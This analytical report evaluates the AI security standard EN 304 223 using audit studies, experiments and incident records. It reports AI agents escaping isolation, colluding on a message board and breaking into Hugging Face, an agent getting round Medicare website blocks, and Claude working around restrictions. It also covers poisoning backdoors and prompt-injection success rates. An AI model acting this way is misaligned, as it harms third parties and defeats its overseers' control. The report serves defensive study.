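The difference may arise because the paper contains two slightly different rules for assigning risk levels. A concern that is "likely" and "moderate" counts as high risk in the definition that accompanies the formula, but as medium risk in the appendix matrix. A few such concerns in each document would account for the difference. The discussion section gives another figure for the NIST framework, 56.41 per cent, which corresponds to 44 concerns. The three documents are nearly level on the reported ratings, so the ICO toolkit's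 apparent last place depends on which rule the researchers applied.

The average RCVS is even less informative. The shares of the root causes always add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI gets a worse score (0.33) than the others (0.25) because it has no unenforceable measures, and so has concerns under three causes instead of four.

The AVPI mostly measures how concentrated the concerns are in one category, although it is meant to measure how exposed a system is to attack. For ALTAI, squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the results gives (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51, which matches the published figure without using any risk scores. The same calculation reproduces the figures for the other two documents. A framework with equally serious concerns spread evenly over the four causes would get the best possible score for four causes,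 however many concerns it had.

The RSI at least summarises the auditors' ratings, and the three averages are close together. But it too ignores the number of faults and inherits the problems of the risk scores. A standards committee would learn much more from the list of 136 concerns than from any of the four metrics.

### Looking for what is absent

A line-by-line audit is good at finding faults in what a document says but less good at finding subjects it never mentions, because there is no line to flag. For example, the grid expert in the 2020 study pointed out a problem that the auditors had missed. Smaller power stations have to follow fewer of the rules, so attackers can use public information to identify them and attack where they probably lack protection.

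One way to find what a framework omits is to check it against a separate list. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) listed ten causes of security failure when governments adopt AI. They then rated five frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its AI framework, on whether they cover each cause fully, partially or not at all. They found that none of the five deals specifically enough with "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools without approval.

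This finding is useful because an organisation can't secure a tool it doesn't know about. But the result of such a comparison depends on which causes are listed. Another of the ten is that employees adopt AI faster than institutions can write rules, and no framework could do much about that. The ratings also need checking, because Salahuddin and colleagues credit NIST's AI framework with an "Explain" function that is not among the four functions they list for it.

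Another way is to ask experts. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, held five scoping interviews and then a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They combined the results as follows:

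Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The experts considered writing AI security standards and developing ways to audit AI companies and systems about equally important, with scores of 32.5 and 36.8. Auditing ranked seventh for importance, and standards just missed the top ten. Standards ranked seventh on the published cost-effectiveness list, which omits auditing because the researchers had already included it in the importance list. Auditing had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score of all 68 projects. It scored much higher than standards because the researchers gave it lower figures for effort and existing work.

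The ranks are less precise than they look because the researchers converted the experts' 1-to-5 importance ratings to a scale on which a 4 became 10 points and a 5 became 100. If all 14 experts rated standards, one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised the average score by 90 ÷ 14, or about 6.4 points, and moved standards from outside the top ten to sixth place in the original scoring. The safest conclusion is that this group thought both projects worthwhile, and that auditing had received less attention relative to its importance.

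Some of the researchers also disclose a financial interest in the findings. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and two of the three co-founded it and hold equity. They state that the recommendations on standards and auditing could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, which employs several of the other researchers, asked its peer reviewers to check whether the method favoured these interests. The workshop participants gave the importance scores, which limits the possible bias, but the researchers supplied the initial list of projects.

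Individual specialists wrote the detailed advice on each priority, so the workshop didn't necessarily endorse it. On standards, the specialists want each one to establish which parts of an AI system need protection, what threatens each part, and what protection is adequate. They want requirements to be measurable wherever possible. A standard for monitoring, for example, should specify how quickly it must detect an attack, how many false alarms are acceptable, and how much of the system it must cover. They cite a requirement to "adequately protect" model weights as an example of what to avoid. EN 304 223 uses the phrase "proportionate protections", which is hardly more specific.

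They also want standards to cover the conversation history and retrieved documents a model uses, because an attacker can spread an attack over several messages. They propose specifying which measures each of RAND's security levels for model weights requires. One of the researchers, Sella Nevo, helped devise those levels.

Gekker and colleagues write of an "absence of agreed-upon AI security standards" seven months after ETSI adopted EN 304 223, and they cite no ETSI document. This is partly because they focus on the most capable AI systems, for which a baseline for shops and charities would be inadequate. But the omission means that their ranking is evidence of demand for standards in general, and ETSI can't use it to decide which of its own provisions to change first.

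### From a fault in the text to harm

Audits are most directly useful to the people who maintain a standard. Stevens and colleagues passed their findings to the payment-card industry through one of their partners, and learned that the next version of the standard would adopt their recommendation to apply the requirements to a company's whole network, not only to the part that holds card data. They also tried to contact the tax authority nine times over three months, but received only automated replies.

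Whether a fault in a standard leads to harm depends on how organisations use it. All four experts in the 2020 study had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, and the grid expert had audited some facilities that did exactly what the standard required and no more. Such facilities lack any protection that the standard omits.

Other organisations do more than the rules require. The experts on the tax rules worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, where a board reviews every request to install software and an automatic system raises an alarm when a new device joins the network. The tax rules required neither measure. The experts also rejected a finding that the rules leave some people's names unprotected, because the city encrypts entire tax records. The rules still had that flaw, however, and it could harm another agency. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues,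 2022), a study of essential service providers, describes organisations adding their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes.

The incidents that Madhavan and colleagues describe can't establish that faults in the text, such as vagueness, cause harm either, though they do show that poor security and oversight can be disastrous. The ones they use to illustrate the NIST framework's faults include the 2015 data breach at the health insurer Anthem and the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. NIST published the framework in January 2023, so nobody involved could have been following it.

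An audit could provide better evidence by tracing an incident at a compliant organisation to a particular gap, but it would not show how many attacks the rest of the standard had stopped.

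## Experiments on whether the required measures stop attacks

Researchers have tested whether many of the required measures stop attacks, including four that EN 304 223 calls for in some form: checking and recording training data, defending against prompt injection, limiting permissions, and publishing hashes of model files. They tested particular techniques rather than the standard itself, and a company could conform by using either a technique that did well in the tests or one that failed.

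Most of the results are attack success rates:

Attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks × 100

Researchers calculate attack success rates in different ways. Some count every attempt separately. Others count a task as compromised if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives a higher rate for the same system.

### Checking and recording training data

Developers have to check and clean their data (5.2.1-4.1) and document where public training data came from (5.2.4-2). How effective the checks need to be depends on how much poisoned data an attacker must get past them for the attack to succeed.

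Earlier researchers expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would mean an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need that many. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

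Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

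The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts an existing model. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

If 250 documents are enough, a filter that removes 90 per cent of poisoned documents offers little protection. The attacker only has to plant about 2,500, which is still a tiny number compared with the size of the public web.

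But gibberish is a mild harm, and Anthropic describes the experiment as testing simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the attack.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial data, trained the models into agents that type commands on a computer, and checked whether the agents would run an attacker's command. The poison survived the later training. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. By that measure, the most effective version of the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts with the smallest model and 92.7 per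 cent with the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. A second version succeeded on only 10.5 per cent with the largest model.

These results took about 500,000 poisoned documents. In the one training run where Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the weaker version, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to every kind of attack, and a filter that removes most of the poisoned documents may help more against attacks that produce harmful commands than against those that produce gibberish. However, success rose with model size, and leading commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters.

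Tests of the filters have given mixed results. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, confirmed that common filters stop standard attacks, but found a subtler kind of poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that four filters for fine-tuning data detected none of the poisoned examples in most configurations.

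Records of data sources can't stop an attack, but they can help a developer respond to one. Suppose a security researcher reports that a website carried poisoned text for two weeks in March. A developer that recorded web addresses and dates can find out whether it copied the site in those two weeks, and which models it trained on the copied text. It can then retrain those models or restrict what they are allowed to do. A developer that recorded its source only as "public web pages" can't check whether its models were affected.

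Tracing a model's bad behaviour back to the document that caused it is much harder. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), existing methods for tracing poisoned data need information that developers of code-completion models don't keep, such as how each piece of data changed the model during training. A list of web addresses doesn't include this information.

Tracing works much better for documents that a system looks up while in use. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a tool that identified poisoned texts with more than 97.4 per cent accuracy and missed fewer than 3.2 per cent of them. A tool like this could help the retailer, because its assistant searches a collection of documents that the retailer controls.

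The experiments support the duty to keep records. They also suggest that ETSI should have required the web address and date rather than only recommending them (5.2.4-2.1), because a record without them is of little use in an investigation. The duty to document sources covers only public data, but fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. For that data, ETSI requires a general audit trail (5.1.2-3) but only recommends naming the sources (5.2.4-1.1).

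The evidence that data checks stop attacks is weaker. The checks are worth having against crude attacks, but a developer can meet provision 5.2.1-4.1 with a filter that would miss every poisoned document.

### Filters and guardrails against prompt injection

EN 304 223 doesn't explicitly require a filter against prompt injection. Its closest requirements are to check inputs (5.2.1-4.1) and to design the system to withstand attacks (5.1.2-2). In practice, AI developers train the model to ignore injected instructions and then add safeguards around it.

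Several AI developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give Anthropic's figures for models that use a web browser. Another VentureBeat article covers an earlier model that operates a computer through its graphical interface.

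| Model and setting | Without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 3.7% | 0% |

The first row uses a different test and a harsher way of counting, so it can't be used to measure how much the later models improved. The safeguards helped in every row, and helped a great deal in the browser tests. The setting also matters. All 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without added safeguards.

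No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but the true attack success rate could still be somewhat above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a system with a true rate of 2.3 per cent would still stop all 129 about one time in 20 (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The system was also protected by both a safeguard that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

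OpenAI's figures, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, show that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct injection attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, or about 75 times as often. The hidden instruction in the retailer's product manual would be an indirect attack.

Newer models have continued to improve on some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. But attack success rates vary widely between developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.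 The retailer's choice of model could matter more than any filter it adds.

Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks usually do much worse once attackers adapt to them. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), adaptation raised attack success rates across seven models from 0.49–4.00 per cent of tasks to 30.66–95.41 per cent. Attacks on the two most resistant models succeeded less often when they required the model to change something in an application than when they required only a false answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, the success rates were 7.90 and 40.57 per cent respectively. This is somewhat reassuring for the retailer, because paying a refund requires a change in an application.

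*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups that had to keep secrets from an attacker who learned from each failure. The only one that succeeded was an output filter, in which ordinary program code checks the model's response before the user sees it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A filter like this probably works best when its programmers can specify exactly what to look for, such as a password. Writing one that recognises a refund the retailer shouldn't pay would be harder, because a fraudulent refund can look just like an honest one.

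These results support combining several defences against prompt injection. Every model in *BrowseSafe++* failed on a substantial share of tasks, so the results don't show that a company can "ensure" that its system will "withstand" attacks, as 5.1.2-2 requires. They would fit a requirement to measure the success rate, state how hard the testers tried, and limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

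### Limiting permissions and separating trusted from untrusted input

Limiting a model's permissions (5.1.2-6) has an advantage over instructing the model not to misuse them, because ordinary software enforces the limit. Even an attacker who fully controls the assistant's output can't make it take an action that the payment system blocks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a tool that controls an agent's privileges from outside the model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time in a simulated Slack workplace chat, 19 per cent in a banking application and 0 per cent in an office workspace, an unweighted average of about 26 per cent. With Progent, the average was 4.2 per cent. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time.

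This is the most encouraging result for any measure that EN 304 223 clearly requires, though it rests on a single hand-written adaptive attack. The paper calls the contrast with defences inside the prompt suggestive but not conclusive. In the office workspace, the limit couldn't improve security because the attacks were already failing.

Hu and colleagues also recommend limiting an agent's permissions to protect against poisoned models. No matter how an attacker triggers the hidden behaviour, the agent still has to carry out an action, and software can block that action or ask a person to confirm it.

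Limits also block legitimate work. An assistant with no permissions would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so a low rate alone doesn't prove that a limit is good. Suppose the retailer gets 1,000 refund requests a month, of which 150 are for more than €50 and go to staff. If each takes four minutes to review, staff spend ten hours a month on reviews, and 150 customers wait longer for their money. Most retailers would probably accept that. A €5 limit would stop more fraud, but staff would handle nearly every refund.

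The experiment supports 5.1.2-6 as written, although an assistant that may refund up to €50 can still pay a fraudulent claim for €49.

EN 304 223 has no provision on a related measure, separating trusted input (the company's own instructions) from untrusted input (text that anyone could have written, such as emails and supplier manuals). A company can label the untrusted text and instruct the model not to obey it, but this works only if the model follows that instruction. Alternatively, the company can use ordinary software to stop untrusted text from influencing certain actions.

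The evidence above favours the second method, since the output filter and Progent both worked from outside the model, but it is indirect because neither test isolated the effect of separating inputs. Strict separation would also make the assistant less useful. If nothing in a supplier's manual could affect a refund, the assistant could quote the warranty terms to a customer but couldn't apply them, and staff would have to decide the claim.

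### Hashes of model files

Developers who share model components must publish cryptographic hashes for them (5.2.4-1.2). A hash is a short code used to check whether a file has changed. Changing even one of a model's billions of numbers produces a completely different hash. With a 256-bit hash, an accidental change has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going unnoticed, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

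Hash checking hardly needs an attack experiment, because its strength comes from mathematics. But a matching hash proves only that the recipient's file is identical to the one someone used to calculate the published hash.

| What happened | Does the hash match? |
|---|---|
| The download was corrupted, or an attacker altered the file on the way | No |
| An attacker replaced both the file and the published hash | Yes |
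| The developer trained on poisoned data without knowing it | Yes |
| A dishonest developer built in a backdoor | Yes |
| The recipient compressed the model to save memory | No, although nothing is wrong |

If a hash is on the same website as the model, an attacker who controls the site can change both, as the second row shows. ETSI therefore claims too much when it says that hashes allow recipients to verify the "authenticity" of components. The recipient needs to get the hash through a separate channel, or the developer needs to sign it digitally, which shows who published it. EN 304 223 requires neither, and it doesn't specifically require the recipient to compare the hashes, although its general duty to authenticate assets (5.2.1-2) could cover this.

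Hu and colleagues' experiment shows how serious the problem in the third row could be. Their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model, and never produced the attacker's command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks. A developer could unknowingly release a model like this with a correct hash. The recipient could check the hash, re-run the usual capability tests as 5.2.3-3 requires, and find nothing wrong.

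For the fraud-detection company in ETSI's guide, which found an undocumented model on a public website, a hash would therefore confirm only that the company had the same file as everyone else who downloaded the model. To decide whether to trust the model, the company would need to know who made it and from what data, and would still have to limit what the model can do.

The hash requirement is sound for its narrow purpose of detecting tampering after release, and a developer can calculate a hash in minutes. But a company or its assessor would be wrong to treat a matching hash as evidence that the model is safe.

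### From success rates to incidents

A laboratory rate gives the chance that an attack works once someone tries it under test conditions. The number of incidents also depends on how often attackers try:

Expected successful attacks = number of attempts × success rate per attempt

Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks on one company's assistant succeed 4 per cent of the time and it faces ten attempts a year, while attacks on another's succeed 0.5 per cent of the time and it faces 10,000. The first company should expect 0.4 successful attacks a year and the second 50, even though the second has the safer system. Laboratory tests can't show how many attempts a system will face in real use, because the researchers decide how many to make. TechRepublic therefore warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

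The success rate also depends on who is attacking. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers on the same model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. To predict its losses, a company would have to know which of the two its real attackers resemble. Criminals may be less skilled than a specialised AI system, like those who only cropped and blurred images to fool a phishing detector, or they may use such a system themselves.

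Calculations that treat repeated attempts as independent can greatly overstate the danger, because some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others. A single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6 per cent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 86 per cent of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰). The 87 per cent chance calculated earlier for the retailer's 200 fraudulent accounts also assumed independent attempts, so it may be too high.

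Model rankings can also change with the test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models, first with single prompts and then with whole conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, at about 8 per cent. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 per cent on single prompts to 73 per cent in conversations. Switching on one model's reasoning mode roughly halved its rate in conversations. A buyer who compared models only on single prompts could easily choose the wrong one for a chatbot.

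Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, note that an attack success rate applies to a particular test session and may not be reproducible. They suggest repeating the test to get a rough benchmark, and warn against comparing different applications by success rate alone. A banking chatbot, for example, should be tested with attacks related to banking.

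Finally, an attack that succeeds in a laboratory may cause no loss in practice. The retailer's staff might cancel the refund before the money leaves, or the attacker might decide that €50 isn't worth the effort. A single success can also lead to further harm if it gives the attacker a password that opens other systems. A test that counts every success equally doesn't measure these differences.

Laboratory tests are much better for comparing measures than for forecasting incidents. If the retailer runs the same attacks on its assistant with and without a filter, the difference in results is good evidence of what the filter does against those attacks. To estimate how many incidents the filter prevents, the retailer would also need to know how many people attack the assistant and how.

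## Records of AI security incidents

Incident records might show how often real attackers strike and what they try, and can reveal problems that a standard's writers didn't foresee. But the main records weren't designed to test standards, and they lack most of the information such a test needs.

### What the main records contain

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI in real use. Each entry combines published reports of an incident with details such as the sector, technology, country, date and how people found out. The database covers many kinds of harm, including car crashes and unfair hiring decisions as well as hacked chatbots. The OECD runs a similar monitor of AI incidents and hazards. MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS list of attack techniques, also has a website for sharing AI incident reports.

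Vulnerability catalogues list flaws, whether or not anyone has used them in an attack. The best known, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a unique number so that a software maker and its customers know they are discussing the same one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE entries for flaws in several AI assistants, including GitHub Copilot.

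Many weaknesses in AI don't suit this kind of catalogue, which works best when a flaw belongs to one version of a product and an update removes it. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI. They found that developers can only partly patch many of them, and that some persist from one version of a model to the next. The researchers want clear criteria for fitting AI weaknesses into the existing catalogues.

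### Who gets into the records

An incident usually enters a public database because someone published a story about it, which favours famous companies and striking harms. A retailer that lost €10,000 to fake refunds would probably tell its insurer and not a journalist. Companies that look hard for their own failures and publish them can also seem less secure than companies that don't look.

The records omit attacks that nobody notices. Alhajjar and colleagues rate weaknesses in training data as the greatest overall risk, and report that existing tools struggle to detect many ways of exploiting AI systems. If the records contain few cases of data poisoning, attackers may seldom use it or victims may seldom find out, and the records alone can't settle which. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing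 and stolen passwords, which supports the first explanation.

Incident databases also don't count the systems at risk, so they show changes in the number of incidents but not in the rate per system. If recorded incidents rise from 100 to 150 a year while the number of AI systems in use doubles, the rate per system falls by a quarter.

For judging standards, the worst omission is that the AI Incident Database has no standard field for whether the victim followed one. Even that field would not be enough without figures for everyone else. The comparison that matters is:

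Relative risk = (victims that followed the standard ÷ all organisations that followed it) ÷ (victims that did not ÷ all organisations that did not)

Judging whether a standard reduces incidents requires knowing how many organisations followed it, not only how many victims did. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 similar organisations suffer an incident, and 20 of those 100 followed a standard. If 200 of the 1,000 followed it, followers and non-followers suffered incidents at the same rate (20 ÷ 200 and 80 ÷ 800 are both 10 per cent), so the relative risk is 1, which is consistent with a useless standard. If 500 followed it, the rates are 4 and 16 per cent, so followers suffered incidents a quarter as often, which is consistent with a very good one.

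### The 480-incident study

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to work around the missing field by looking for signs of compliance in the incident reports. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They checked these against parts of the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

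In the researchers' best-known finding, 370 of the 480 incidents (77.1 per cent) showed no evidence of the post-market monitoring in Article 72 of the AI Act. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how those systems perform in use. The researchers also found no sign of a formal incident report in 82.9 per cent of the cases where they thought one was due, and no sign of a data protection impact assessment in 99.6 per cent of incidents.

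The researchers produced these figures with software that searched the incident reports for keywords and combined the results with details from the database. To identify monitoring, the software searched for words about it and checked how people had discovered the incident. If a newspaper reports that a shop's chatbot gave customers false information about refunds, the journalist has no reason to mention monitoring, so the software finds no evidence of it even if the shop monitors the chatbot every day. A data protection impact assessment is usually an internal document, so its absence from a news story is even weaker evidence that none was done. The researchers leave a comparison of their automated coding with expert judgements to future work, so its error rate is unknown.

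They also treated missing evidence differently under the two laws. Under the GDPR, they classified 92.2 per cent of the 219 relevant incidents as "insufficient evidence" and judged only 4.1 per cent non-compliant. Under the AI Act, they reported the 77.1 per cent as non-compliance. The gap between the two non-compliance figures comes mainly from this difference in classification, so it does not show that companies obey the GDPR much more often.

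Another problem with the AI Act figure is that nobody could have broken Article 72 in most of these cases. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but its monitoring and reporting duties were not yet in force when the study appeared. Article 72 also covers only high-risk systems, whereas the 77.1 per cent is a share of all 480 incidents. At most, the figure shows how seldom the public can see evidence of monitoring after an incident, which is a fair complaint about transparency. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding of non-compliance in their method.

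Mumtaz and colleagues also found that companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the rest to light. The software rated 21 of the 24 (87.5 per cent) as wholly or partly compliant with the AI Act, against about 24 of the other 456 (5.3 per cent). The researchers suggest that internal monitoring may lead to better compliance. But one of the two things the software used to judge compliance with Article 72 was how people discovered the incident, so an incident that a company's monitoring caught would almost automatically count as evidence of monitoring. The method therefore produces part of the gap. The researchers also warn that the group of 24 is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

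The study has another limitation for assessing EN 304 223. It excluded cases of malicious misuse, scams and impersonation because it examined how organisations govern the systems they deploy. The remaining cases include discrimination and accidents as well as security failures, so the sample isn't a list of attacks against which to check the standard.

In 57.5 per cent of the incidents, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had happened and outsiders had complained. Companies can evidently switch a system off, but they find it harder to notice when they need to. EN 304 223 makes most of its provisions for detecting such problems optional.

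### Four events of 2026

Detailed accounts of single events can show whether a standard would have applied and what it would have required. Four events from 2026 are useful for this, but they can't show how common such events are, because they are too few and, like the database entries, are known through publicity.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its internal systems in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder appeared to be a group of autonomous AI agents and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and didn't yet know whose agents they were.

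The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than in its products. It had set the agents up to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their answers. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied one week of activity, so their account is incomplete.

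OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what the team's finding meant. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate once it knew what to look for.

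**The Medicare portal.** After the July attack, OpenAI searched its past tests and training runs for other misbehaviour. It found that in June an agent researching public medical spending had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website had blocked the agent from getting certain information, and the agent found a way round the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

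OpenAI and the Australian government both responded slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message the following afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government hadn't detected the breach on its own and that its investigation will examine why.

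The public account also changed. In September, the deputy prime minister called the agent's contact with another health agency's website entirely normal, but the later timeline describes an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data there. A database entry based on the first reports would now be wrong.

**Claude on real websites.** In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

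People whom the FBI has linked to North Korea stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They posed as recruiters and infected an employee's computer in September, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to carry out the theft. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* attributes the attack to a flaw in the AI tool, but neither article explains what the tool was for or what it had permission to do.

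The table compares the four events with EN 304 223. The third column contains judgements because the public accounts don't show which provisions each company was already meeting.

| Event | Most relevant provisions | Would meeting them have helped? | What no provision covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Separate environments (5.2.2-3, required); incident plan (5.2.2-5, required); log analysis (5.4.2-2, recommended) | Log analysis probably would, if it had included the tests. The other two would have helped less, because OpenAI already had isolated environments and a response plan | Stopping a model under test from attacking outsiders; unauthorised cooperation between agents |
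| Medicare portal | Logging (5.4.2-1, required); log analysis (5.4.2-2, recommended) | They could have revealed the breach much sooner, but might not have prevented it | Access that an agent takes without permission; telling the victim |
| Claude on real websites | Minimum permissions (5.1.2-6, required); human oversight (5.1.4-1, recommended) | Probably, if Anthropic had withheld live internet access or had staff approve actions on outside websites | What an agent should do when it meets a restriction |
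| Theft from Binance | Minimum permissions (5.1.2-6, required); review of access (5.2.2-1, required); log analysis (5.4.2-2, recommended) | Possibly. Tighter limits on the AI tool could have blocked one step, depending on what the tool needed for its job | Fake recruiters, infected laptops and the approval of large transfers, which belong to conventional cybersecurity |

It is unclear whether EN 304 223 applied to all of these systems, because ETSI did not write it for academic research on systems that nobody will deploy. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was only for internal research at OpenAI. OpenAI is not a university, but a company could argue that such a model is out of scope until it decides to release it. The argument is weaker for the attack as a whole, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and for Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which is a kind of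 deployment. But a standard whose scope depends on deployment plans is a poor fit for models that can do damage during testing.

A company could meet the requirement for separate environments and still have the incident. OpenAI had isolated its test environments and checked the isolation, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. ETSI says the provision is meant to keep private training data inside. An assessor following that reason would check whether data could leak out, and might not check whether the model could get out.

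OpenAI also had an incident response plan, which it is now strengthening. Provision 5.2.2-5 doesn't specify who can stop a system or how quickly, but under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An assessor could use the record of past alerts to check whether staff followed such a rule.

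The requirement to test the plan could help companies find problems before an incident. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A rehearsal with realistic logs would have revealed the problem earlier.

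### Attackers outside, or the system itself

In three of the four events, the AI system itself acted against other people's computers. EN 304 223 mostly addresses the opposite situation, in which outsiders attack the AI system. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to manage security risks "to their systems" but doesn't mention risks from those systems. The duty to withstand adversarial attacks doesn't fit the Medicare portal break-in either, because no public account suggests that anyone manipulated the agent responsible. The CEN/CENELEC draft is narrower still, because it focuses on malicious third parties.

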